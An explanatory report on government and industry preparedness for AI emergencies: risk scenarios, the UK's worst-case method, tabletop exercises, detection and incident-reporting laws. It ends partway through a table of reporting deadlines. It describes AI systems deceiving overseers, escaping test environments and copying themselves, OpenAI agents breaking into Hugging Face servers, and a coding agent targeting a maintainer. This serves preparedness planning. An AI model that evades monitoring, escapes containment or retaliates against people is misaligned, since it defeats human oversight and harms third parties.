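# Planning for AI safety failures: worst-case preparation and crisis communication

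## What does it mean to prepare for AI safeguards failing?

AI emergency preparedness means getting ready for serious harm from artificial intelligence. It covers plans, trained people, legal powers and equipment, most of which take too long to put together once an emergency has begun. Most AI safety work aims instead to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments have prepared for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks for decades, but preparation for AI emergencies is only a few years old. In an early account, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to urgent national security threats from AI. In September 2024 an international group of AI experts, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, called on governments to set up institutions to prepare for AI emergencies, according to *Emergency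 Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### The emergency-management cycle

Emergency managers commonly divide their work into prevention, preparedness, response and recovery. In a town on a river that floods, prevention means building levees, and preparedness means stocking sandbags and marking evacuation routes in case the levees break. Response means moving people out when the water rises, and recovery means repairing homes and finding out why the levee gave way. The phases form a cycle because what the town learns should change how the next levee is built. China's Emergency Response Law has its own four phases, from prevention to recovery, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

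Nearly all of what people usually call AI safeguards are preventive measures. Developers and government AI safety institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a weapon. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, add filters to catch what the training misses, and restrict who may use the riskiest functions. The companies that build the most capable models also publish safety policies, called frontier safety frameworks.

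Some of these policies include a limited form of preparedness called "if-then commitments". A company names a dangerous ability in advance (the "if") and the measures it will take once a model has that ability (the "then"). *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) compares the tests for these abilities to tripwires. There is no need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold, as long as someone notices that it has. But the paper also points out that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, that outsiders can't reliably confirm a crossing, and that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

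A company's policy also cannot settle many questions. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what law would let officials make the cloud provider shut the machines down? Testing the model, however well, doesn't answer these questions, and somebody has to answer them beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues argue that as companies and governments adopt more safeguards, states have more of this work to do, because each new threshold is also a point at which someone will expect the state to act.

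### Incidents, emergencies and crises

People in this field often use the words "incident", "emergency" and "crisis", but not consistently. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Nguyen, published by the nonprofit The Future Society, with distinguishing AI incidents from emergencies and crises.

An AI incident, the broadest of the three, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, at any scale. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a working definition of this kind but notes that there was no consensus as of July 2025. One disagreement is over whether near misses count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "hazard" for circumstances that plausibly could. The AI Incident Database, a public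 catalogue, counts both harms and near-harms, including alleged ones. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) collects these definitions along with the legal ones, which set different boundaries.

Near misses are worth counting because they can show how much harm a failure could have done. In under three minutes, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rate the actual harm as low but the harm an attacker could have done as severe.

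An AI emergency is an incident serious and urgent enough to need a coordinated government response. The word "crisis" has a looser meaning. DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, written for people who plan for business disruption, defines a crisis as an incident whose consequences technical staff can no longer deal with. Top executives then have to take over, answer to outsiders and coordinate what everyone says.

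If an AI system in one hospital recommends a wrong dose and a nurse catches it, that is an incident. If the same fault appears in hospitals across the country that all rely on the same model, the health ministry has an emergency. It becomes a crisis if ministers cannot tell which hospitals are safe and patients start avoiding hospitals.

### Three routes to an emergency

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by many governments, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from society's growing dependence on AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, bases its crisis scenarios on these categories. For planning a response, it helps to adjust the categories slightly, grouping malfunctions with dependence because dependence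 determines how far a malfunction will spread, and treating loss of control separately because switching the system off may not work.

Misuse, in which someone uses an AI system to do harm, is the easiest route to picture. Wilkinson and colleagues give the examples of a small group that engineers a pathogen, and of a coup that combines automated propaganda, fake recordings of national leaders and cyberattacks on the state. Smaller cases have already happened. Gomez and colleagues describe a state-sponsored group with links to China that used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic was able to detect and disrupt the campaign because the attackers were using its service. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, has no account to close. Much the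 same is true if a foreign power steals the files of a closed model, a scenario that Wasil and colleagues worked through in 2024.

An AI crisis could start by accident. An autonomous weapon might pick the wrong target and start an international conflict, or AI systems that run power grids, transport or finance might fail one after another. Wilkinson and colleagues worry in particular that a simultaneous failure across the few large AI providers could bring down banks, hospitals and food distribution. In the nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and paralysed financial institutions around the world in July 2024. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian emergency responder, treats that outage as a glimpse of what an AI crisis might look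 like. The outage is a good example of how widely institutions can depend on one supplier, but a weaker guide to how hard an AI failure might be to diagnose, since CrowdStrike knew within hours which file was at fault.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It has the least history of the three, so planners rely on scenarios. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, a company's AI system has already made its research two to three times faster, and early estimates are that the next version will make it ten times faster. Tests show that the new system is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. Safety staff fear that it could soon hack its way out of the company's secure research space and copy itself to a remote data centre. In daily use it generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators do not believe they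 could tell if it were lying. The company fears that a less cautious competitor will get there first, so it sets the system to work on AI research anyway, and capabilities grow until nobody can control the process. Most of this remains hypothetical, although developers now use their own models across the company, including to build new models and check their safety. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats loss of control as a distinct class of emergency.

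A real event may involve more than one route. For example, a cyberattack could set off a market panic, or an accidental breakdown could give attackers an opening.

### How they differ from floods and ordinary cyberattacks

The most obvious difference between AI failures and industrial accidents is speed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* estimates that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas an AI malfunction or coordinated misuse could spread through connected networks in minutes. The claim about AI is a forecast, but the CrowdStrike update shows that a software fault can spread around the world about that fast.

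Unlike a flood, an AI emergency would probably look at first like something else, such as a routine outage or security breach, and investigators might find out only much later, or never, that AI had played a part. This matters because the right response depends on the cause. If a system has broken, its operator will want to restart it as soon as possible, but that could be the worst thing to do if the system is acting against its operators. The cause can be hard to establish even in a small incident. An AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and Gomez and colleagues list both the agent's operator and its underlying model as unidentified.

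A flood is confined to one area, but copies of an AI model may run in thousands of places, and shutting down one copy does not stop the others. In a discussion summarised by The Future Society, experts noted that a model from one country can cause an incident in a second while running on computers in a third.

Public agencies can read river gauges themselves, but the early signs of danger from AI are visible almost entirely to developers, who according to Gomez and colleagues have the least institutional incentive to report them. Even developers have incomplete information. A developer knows how its model behaves in tests, and the business that deploys the model sees how it affects customers, but confidentiality terms in their contracts typically keep each from seeing the other's data. The Future Society found that when something goes wrong, each can therefore plausibly say that the fault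 arose elsewhere.

Ordinary cyberattacks are also fast, cross borders, and leave much of the evidence with private companies. But the response to a cyberattack starts with finding the intruder and locking them out, while an AI system can do great damage without anyone having broken in. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* mentions one way this might happen, through unexpected interactions that cascade across connected systems.

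Finally, the emergency may disrupt the communications and tools that responders need. False messages could flood people's feeds just as officials try to warn them, and governments could lose trust in the lines they normally use to reach each other. Staff who rely on AI tools may have to work without them.

### The case for preparing, and an objection

More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The previous year's list covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. The 2026 meeting added societal resilience, which includes preparing for incidents and responding to them. The participants reasoned that prevention alone was evidently not enough, because misuse and malfunctions had kept growing. They expected AI this powerful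 and widespread to cause some harm even with safeguards in place. They thought the argument was especially strong for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. They also thought institutions should learn from the smaller incidents happening now, because handling failures well takes practice and large failures offer few chances to get it.

This is expert judgement, and incident counts give it only limited support. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, takes the surge in harmful incidents as a sign that current prevention may be falling short, but also links the surge to wider use of AI. A safeguard that fails once in a million uses will fail more often as use grows, even if it works as well as before. This hardly matters for emergency planning, because responders have to deal with however many failures occur, whatever the rate.

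Current capacity to respond to AI safeguard failures looks limited. In a discussion reported by The Future Society, held in London in December 2025 among 36 experts from 12 countries, one theme was that many organisations have never tested their response plans. Aviation and nuclear power make such tests compulsory. The skills and relationships needed for a response take years to build, and governments will find it easier to start before a crisis. At that stage they can draft agreements and, as Chatham House suggests, postpone the contentious questions of enforcement and burden-sharing.

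A critic could reply that planning for failure makes failure more likely. Money and political attention are limited, so emergency planning leaves less of both for making systems safer. Planning can also create what economists call moral hazard, where people take bigger risks because they expect to be protected from the consequences. A company with a polished response plan may feel freer to release a model it has doubts about, and a government that has rehearsed a disaster may begin to think of it as manageable.

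I would not dismiss this.

The London experts were divided. Some preferred to build response capacity step by step, based on actual incidents, because they considered requirements imposed before any harm burdensome, speculative and easy to attack as overreach. On that view, response partly replaces prevention. The Singapore participants acknowledged that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough. In such cases, extra money may do more good if spent on enforcing known precautions than on planning for the aftermath.

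Working through a failure in detail tends to send planners back to prevention, which is the best reply to the concern that preparedness gives companies an excuse to neglect it. Wasil and colleagues set out to improve the government's ability to respond, and one of their recommendations was better protection for model files, because the government might be able to do little after a theft. The Future Society recommends requiring major developers and deployers to demonstrate their response capacity before they put a high-risk system into public use, which would add to what companies must do before release. Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis could break the deadlock over international AI rules, but they say plainly that crises are not desirable. They argue that governments will make rules after a crisis in any case, and will probably make bad ones if they have not prepared.

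This answers the objection that preparing means accepting failure. It is a weaker answer to the concern about moral hazard, because none of these works measures how companies change their behaviour once an emergency plan exists. Some harms also can't be undone by any response, as the London experts who favoured precaution pointed out, so protection against them has to come almost entirely from prevention.

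## How are worst cases chosen and rehearsed?

No government can plan for every way an AI system might fail, so planners choose a few bad cases, work out what each would require, and rehearse them. If they overlook a danger when choosing, they will probably be unprepared for it. The United Kingdom has a detailed method for choosing cases, and a public inquiry has examined how that method failed before Covid-19.

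### Building a reasonable worst-case scenario

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the gravest dangers to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), covers 87 risks, including heatwaves, terrorist attacks and the disruption of satellite services. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst version they find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. Internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence shows how officials did this for an earlier edition, and the current method follows the same outline.

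First, a government department proposes a risk from its own field. To get into the NSRA, the risk must be able to cause a civil emergency or seriously threaten national security, with enough harm to challenge central government. It must also be credible, which under the older guidance generally meant at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For an attack, officials could instead rely on evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. They tried not to keep several scenarios with much the same consequences.

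The department then describes the scenario in enough detail to estimate its effects, using intelligence, data and past events. In the current river flooding scenario, the flooding lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Asking every department for a worst case keeps the comparison fair, since otherwise one might submit a mild flood and another a severe cyberattack.

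Officials then score impact and likelihood. They estimate impact along seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Under the older guidance, they scored indicators within these dimensions, such as deaths, evacuations and public outrage, from zero to five and combined the results. The overall impact score now runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) divides likelihood into five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Officials judge likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Panels of experts from inside and outside government review the work.

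Finally, officials plot the two scores on a matrix. Under the older guidance, they made specific plans mainly for the risks with the worst combinations of scores. For other risks, they prepared for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen is now near the worst corner of the matrix. Its impact is rated catastrophic and its likelihood 5–25%, and in its scenario half the population falls ill.

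AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. The government classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies, so the system does cover AI-assisted cyberattacks. The 2026 register also adds an entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. But Mengesha and colleagues argue that the UK leaves out the sudden and unfamiliar crises that advanced AI might cause, because it treats AI as a slow pressure and requires likelihood estimates.

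### When nobody knows the likelihood

In 2018, officials told the new health secretary that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because the twentieth century had three, and estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. The government's risk assessment also had a scenario for other emerging diseases, based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The 2019 edition assumed 820,000 deaths in the influenza scenario and 200 in the emerging disease scenario.

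Covid-19 was not influenza, and it spread far more widely than SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that officials had let one scenario stand for all pandemics, so they gave too little thought to the skills and equipment that another kind might require. The Inquiry rejected the defence that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. Dame Deirdre Hine had raised part of this problem in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, where she was uneasy that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

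The influenza scenario also left out anything the government might do to slow the disease. Planners came to treat mass illness as a given, so they concentrated on coping with it and neglected testing, contact tracing and isolation. Planners could make the same mistake with an AI scenario. If it assumes that a faulty model will reach every hospital in the country, they may prepare to treat the injured patients without considering who could stop the model from spreading after the first ten hospitals.

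Officials had three past cases to count for pandemics, but they have none for loss of control, and experts' forecasts for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude. Officials therefore cannot reliably tell whether such a risk passes a 1-in-100,000 threshold or which band it belongs in. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the NSRA in 2021 and recommended that officials not set priorities mainly by likelihood. It wanted them to develop a range of scenarios for each risk and give more weight to impact and preparedness, and the Inquiry agreed.

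One practical objection is that more scenarios mean more work for the same experts, and beyond some number planners will stop reading them. Katharine Hammond, who until 2020 ran the unit responsible for the NSRA, told the Inquiry that the unit did not realistically have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. The government has nonetheless moved towards the Academy's view. It is reviewing the method, including the use of multiple scenarios, and expects to make changes from 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

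### An invented example

The table below uses invented figures for a government considering four AI scenarios to show how much damage one bad likelihood estimate can do. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. The last column shows what happens if the fourth scenario is 100 times more likely than planners thought.

| Invented scenario | Chance over five years | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Expected harm after correction |
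|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to an AI model that hospitals and banks share | 20% | £5 billion | £1.0 billion | £1.0 billion |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid | 3% | £20 billion | £0.6 billion | £0.6 billion |
| Pathogen engineered with AI help | 0.1% | £400 billion | £0.4 billion | £0.4 billion |
| AI system escapes onto rented computers | 0.01% | £2,000 billion | £0.2 billion | £20 billion |

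The escape moves from last place to first, with 20 times the expected harm of the faulty update. An error of this size is easy to make when the estimate starts at 1 in 10,000 and nobody has seen the event happen. The UK's broad bands would reduce the effect. The lowest covers everything under 0.2%, so the escape would rise only to the border between the second and third bands. However, the bands also give a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-100,000 risk the same score.

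Suppose the government can afford only some of five capabilities. One crude way to value each is to add up the expected harm of every scenario in which it would help.

| Invented capability | Where it would help | Value before correction | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty team with contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and health agencies | All four scenarios | £2.2 billion | £22.0 billion |
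| Offline procedures for hospitals and banks | Faulty update, grid attack, escape | £1.8 billion | £21.6 billion |
| Agreements to restore an earlier version of a model | Faulty update | £1.0 billion | £1.0 billion |
| Power to have rented computers shut down | Grid attack, escape | £0.8 billion | £20.6 billion |
| Stockpile of masks and vaccines | Pathogen | £0.4 billion | £0.4 billion |

The shutdown power ranked below the restoration agreements before the correction, but is about 20 times as valuable as them after it. The duty team and the offline procedures rank first and second in both cases. A planner with no likelihood estimates would have picked the same two by counting the scenarios in which each capability helps.

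Counting scenarios can also undervalue a capability that is rarely useful but has no substitute. The stockpile comes joint last because it helps in only one scenario, even though nothing else on the list would protect people from infection. A government would need at least one more rule for such capabilities. The sums also overstate each capability's benefit, because they count all the harm in a scenario when the capability would prevent only some of it.

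### Capability-based planning on a larger scale

Mengesha and colleagues built a much larger version of the second table, without the likelihoods. Their method is a form of capability-based planning, which means identifying abilities that would help across many scenarios instead of judging which scenario is most likely. Defence and homeland security planners have used this approach since the early 2000s.

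They began with four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. For each class they chose three features with two possible values. For cyber threats, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether the system acts alone or waits for human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring more severe scenarios when several fitted. This produced a library of just under 30 scenarios. They used this method to avoid choosing scenarios based on recent news. When the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 of them involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also emphasized terrorism.

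Each of the 65 capabilities in the study combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. Raters work through a scenario as a series of moments and find the earliest one at which a sensible government would use the capability. They then answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. They also score its effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

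A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario that calls for it (A = 1), provided it is at least partly effective (E ≥ 2) and its side effects are not severe (X ≤ 2). An "insurance" rule counts only scenarios at least as severe as a global catastrophe in which the capability helps and has no substitute. That rule could still justify the stockpile in the invented example.

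The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and presents its results as an illustration. It judged that governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. The gap between what scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, against 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. The lower figures for biological and cyber threats are plausible, since health and cybersecurity agencies already exist. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response.

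Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities strong enough to change the course of a crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system met it in 32%. Coordination is therefore useful in almost every scenario, but it is almost never enough by itself. Investment in containment is harder to justify because fewer scenarios call for it.

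These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' own guesses about things governments have never tried. The method leaves out likelihoods but still isn't neutral, because if each scenario counts equally, whoever decides how many to include for each class is in effect setting the weights. The method also doesn't show when a government should buy a capability or whether it already has it. The UK checks its existing capabilities separately through the National Capabilities Assessment, which covers 23 response capabilities. In 2026 a dedicated team set out to find holes in the assessment for the first time. But the assessment measures preparedness against the government's existing worst-case scenarios, so if an AI scenario is missing, it cannot reveal a gap that only that scenario would expose.

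### Finding scenarios in the first place

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early attempt to assess how prepared the US government was for specific AI emergencies. Two of their three scenarios, loss of control and the theft of a model's files, appeared in the previous section. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they described the threat and how it could plausibly unfold, asked how the government could detect and respond to it, and listed the gaps in the government's preparedness.

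The stories contain details that a list of risks would miss. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees at the company fear that its new system threatens national security, but they do not know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Two of the paper's recommendations address that problem: regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency. The paper presents its scenarios as plausible, not certain, and acknowledges that reality will never match one exactly. Three hand-picked stories still cover only a small part of what could go wrong, and all three begin with a very capable model at a single developer.

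Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering technique used in aviation, rail and defence, is a more systematic way to look for worst cases. It is based on the idea that accidents often come from how parts interact, even when no part has broken. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, and what information comes back. Next they ask how each control action could become unsafe, whether because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, they work out what could cause each of these problems, and the results are called loss scenarios.

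For the faulty dosing model in the previous section, one control action is a hospital's order to suspend it. The order might never come because each ward sees only one odd dose. It might come too late because the manager needs the supplier's agreement, or stay in force so long that overworked staff start making errors. Planners could use each of these scenarios directly in an exercise, without estimating its likelihood or finding a precedent.

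In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in its services. Had they done the analysis earlier, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging for outages, but less so for emergencies that spread across many organisations, because analysts have to know the control structure before they can map it. Mylius proposes STPA as a complement to AI companies' existing practices. As of September 2025, their published safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but described no systematic method of finding hazards.

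### Should planners ignore probability?

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, is a well-known defender of planning for cases because they would be terrible, with little regard for how likely they are. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he objects that modern societies equate thinking in probabilities with reason itself, and he proposes putting more emphasis on consequences. A reviewer of the book explained the difference with a nuclear plant. Some people ask how likely it is to melt down, while others ask what would happen if something went badly wrong there. Clarke would still ask the first question. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that thinking about what is possible should balance thinking about what is probable.

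In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotions lead people to focus on a bad outcome and largely ignore its odds. His clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer for the cash loss rose from $1 when the chance was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

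Sunstein also ran his own experiment, in which 83 law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer from about $71 to $194 when the description was plain, and from about $133 to $241 when the description dwelt on the pain of the disease. The relative increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The firmer finding is that the students responded weakly to the odds in both versions.

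Governments can make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) recounts the "1% doctrine" that the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Dick Cheney, then US vice president. Cheney reportedly held that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as though it were certain. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such reasoning dangerous because it replaces analysis with fear. It also offers no way to choose between two threats that each have a 1% chance.

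Sunstein and Clarke are closer than they first appear. In a footnote, Sunstein accepts that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case by following the maximin principle, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Five years later, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein (2007) warned against both utterly neglecting such dangers and panicking about them.

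For AI, the answer should therefore depend on the emergency. Software outages are common enough that planners can estimate how often they happen, so Sunstein's warning applies in full. Loss of control is much closer to his exception. Even there, maximin gives uncertain guidance, because precautions have worst cases too. Lockdowns helped cause a 25% fall in UK economic output between February and April 2020, a risk officials had not assessed beforehand. A government that switched off a widely used AI service to stop a suspected escape might halt hospitals over a false alarm. Planners therefore still need some sense of how likely the threat is before they take a drastic step, but they need it much less before naming a duty team or printing offline procedures, which are cheap and do little harm if the emergency never comes.

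### Rehearsing the plan

Organisations usually test a plan without disrupting real services by holding a tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers talk through an invented crisis. The organisers first decide what to test, such as whether a health ministry can suspend an AI system across the country within two hours. They then write a scenario and invite the people who would have to act in a real crisis. During the exercise, a facilitator describes the opening situation and then releases new information in stages, which exercise planners call "injects".

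For the faulty dosing model, the first inject might be reports of odd doses from three hospitals. Officials would have to decide whether to warn other hospitals. Then the supplier says its contracts prevent it from naming its other customers. An hour later in the scenario, a fourth hospital reports that it has switched the model off and can't find enough staff to check doses by hand. Observers write down who made each decision, what information they lacked and where two people each thought the other was in charge. Afterwards the group discusses what went wrong, and somebody lists the repairs needed, with a person responsible and a deadline for each.

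A gripping scenario can also distort the lessons of an exercise. Sunstein notes that simply discussing an unlikely danger can raise people's concern, even when most of what they hear is reassuring. Officials who spend a day rehearsing one scenario may become too sure that it is the one to prepare for. Changing the scenario between exercises should help.

Exercises are good at exposing gaps, but evidence from the UK suggests that closing them is harder. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the government never properly tested the country's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, and abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The UK did hold exercises in those years, but the Inquiry also found a failure to learn fully from past exercises, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute. It is difficult to prove that a rehearsal improved a later response, because serious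 emergencies are rare and no one can rerun them without the rehearsal.

The UK has since held Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in its history. It ran over three main days and involved national departments, the devolved governments, local responders, businesses and charities. Its early findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and the Cabinet Office aims to publish a full report in winter 2026. Changing the strategy within months is a better sign than holding the exercise, but it will take longer to see whether departments acquire the abilities the strategy describes. Wasil and colleagues called for the United States to hold similar drills regularly for AI emergencies and to revise its plans whenever one exposes a weakness.

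Without such tests, a plan may do little except reassure people. Clarke calls such plans "fantasy documents" in an earlier book, *Mission Improbable: Using Fantasy Documents to Tame Disaster*. They are mainly symbolic. An organisation uses them to assure the public and regulators that it has a danger under control, though it may have little experience of that danger and no realistic way to deal with it.

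The UK may have relied on a plan that did not exist. Between 2008 and 2019, its risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan and received only interim plans from individual health agencies, one of them marked for internal use. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. Even a short tabletop exercise would probably have revealed this, because somebody would have asked for a copy.

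### The "day after" exercises

AI companies have begun to rehearse too. In the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that would cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might begin with a group of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, or with a person finding an unexpected way to misuse an available model.

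An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, by October 2027. They know the technology well and have little obvious reason to make it sound unsafe. But Curi does not say how many insiders there were or define a major event, so it will be hard to tell whether they were right. Their forecast is better evidence of the mood in the industry than of how likely such an event is.

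The exercises also seem to have a narrower purpose than the ones governments run. By Curi's account, the companies test themselves against worst-case scenarios, but their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress before an event, to shape the laws that would follow. The planners assumed that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but would be constrained by the economy's dependence on AI investment and by the open-weight models already in circulation. This is sensible planning for a company, but it prepares for the politics of a disaster, and the account mentions no hospitals, utilities or emergency agencies taking part, though they would have to deal with the disaster itself.

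## How would a government know that an AI emergency has begun?

In a real AI emergency, somebody has to notice an anomaly, realise that it matters and tell the authorities, who then have to decide whether it calls for an emergency response. A warning can stall at any of these steps, which a tabletop exercise skips when the facilitator announces that the crisis has started.

### Who sees the first signs

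In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's own technical report to describe the preceding weeks. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to the agents. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agent that later hacked Hugging Face was free for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

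OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Those signals probably look clearer now than they did then, since security teams investigate many alerts that come to nothing. Still, the monitoring tool worked on 27 June. With a rule set in advance, such as stopping any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, the staff on call would not have had to judge the danger themselves.

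Other emergencies would first show up outside AI companies. Nurses would probably be the first to see the faulty dosing model's errors, one hospital at a time. Gomez and colleagues describe several influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news, all funded by Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. They write that even complete data from every AI developer would not have revealed the pattern. It took intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors to connect the campaigns. A government therefore needs a way to collect reports from hospitals, security researchers and the public as well as from AI companies.

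### Who must report, and how fast

Developers hold most of the early evidence, so several governments now require them to report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

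- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

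A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definitions but has a much shorter deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

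The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

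| Law or code | Usual deadline for a first report | Faster deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
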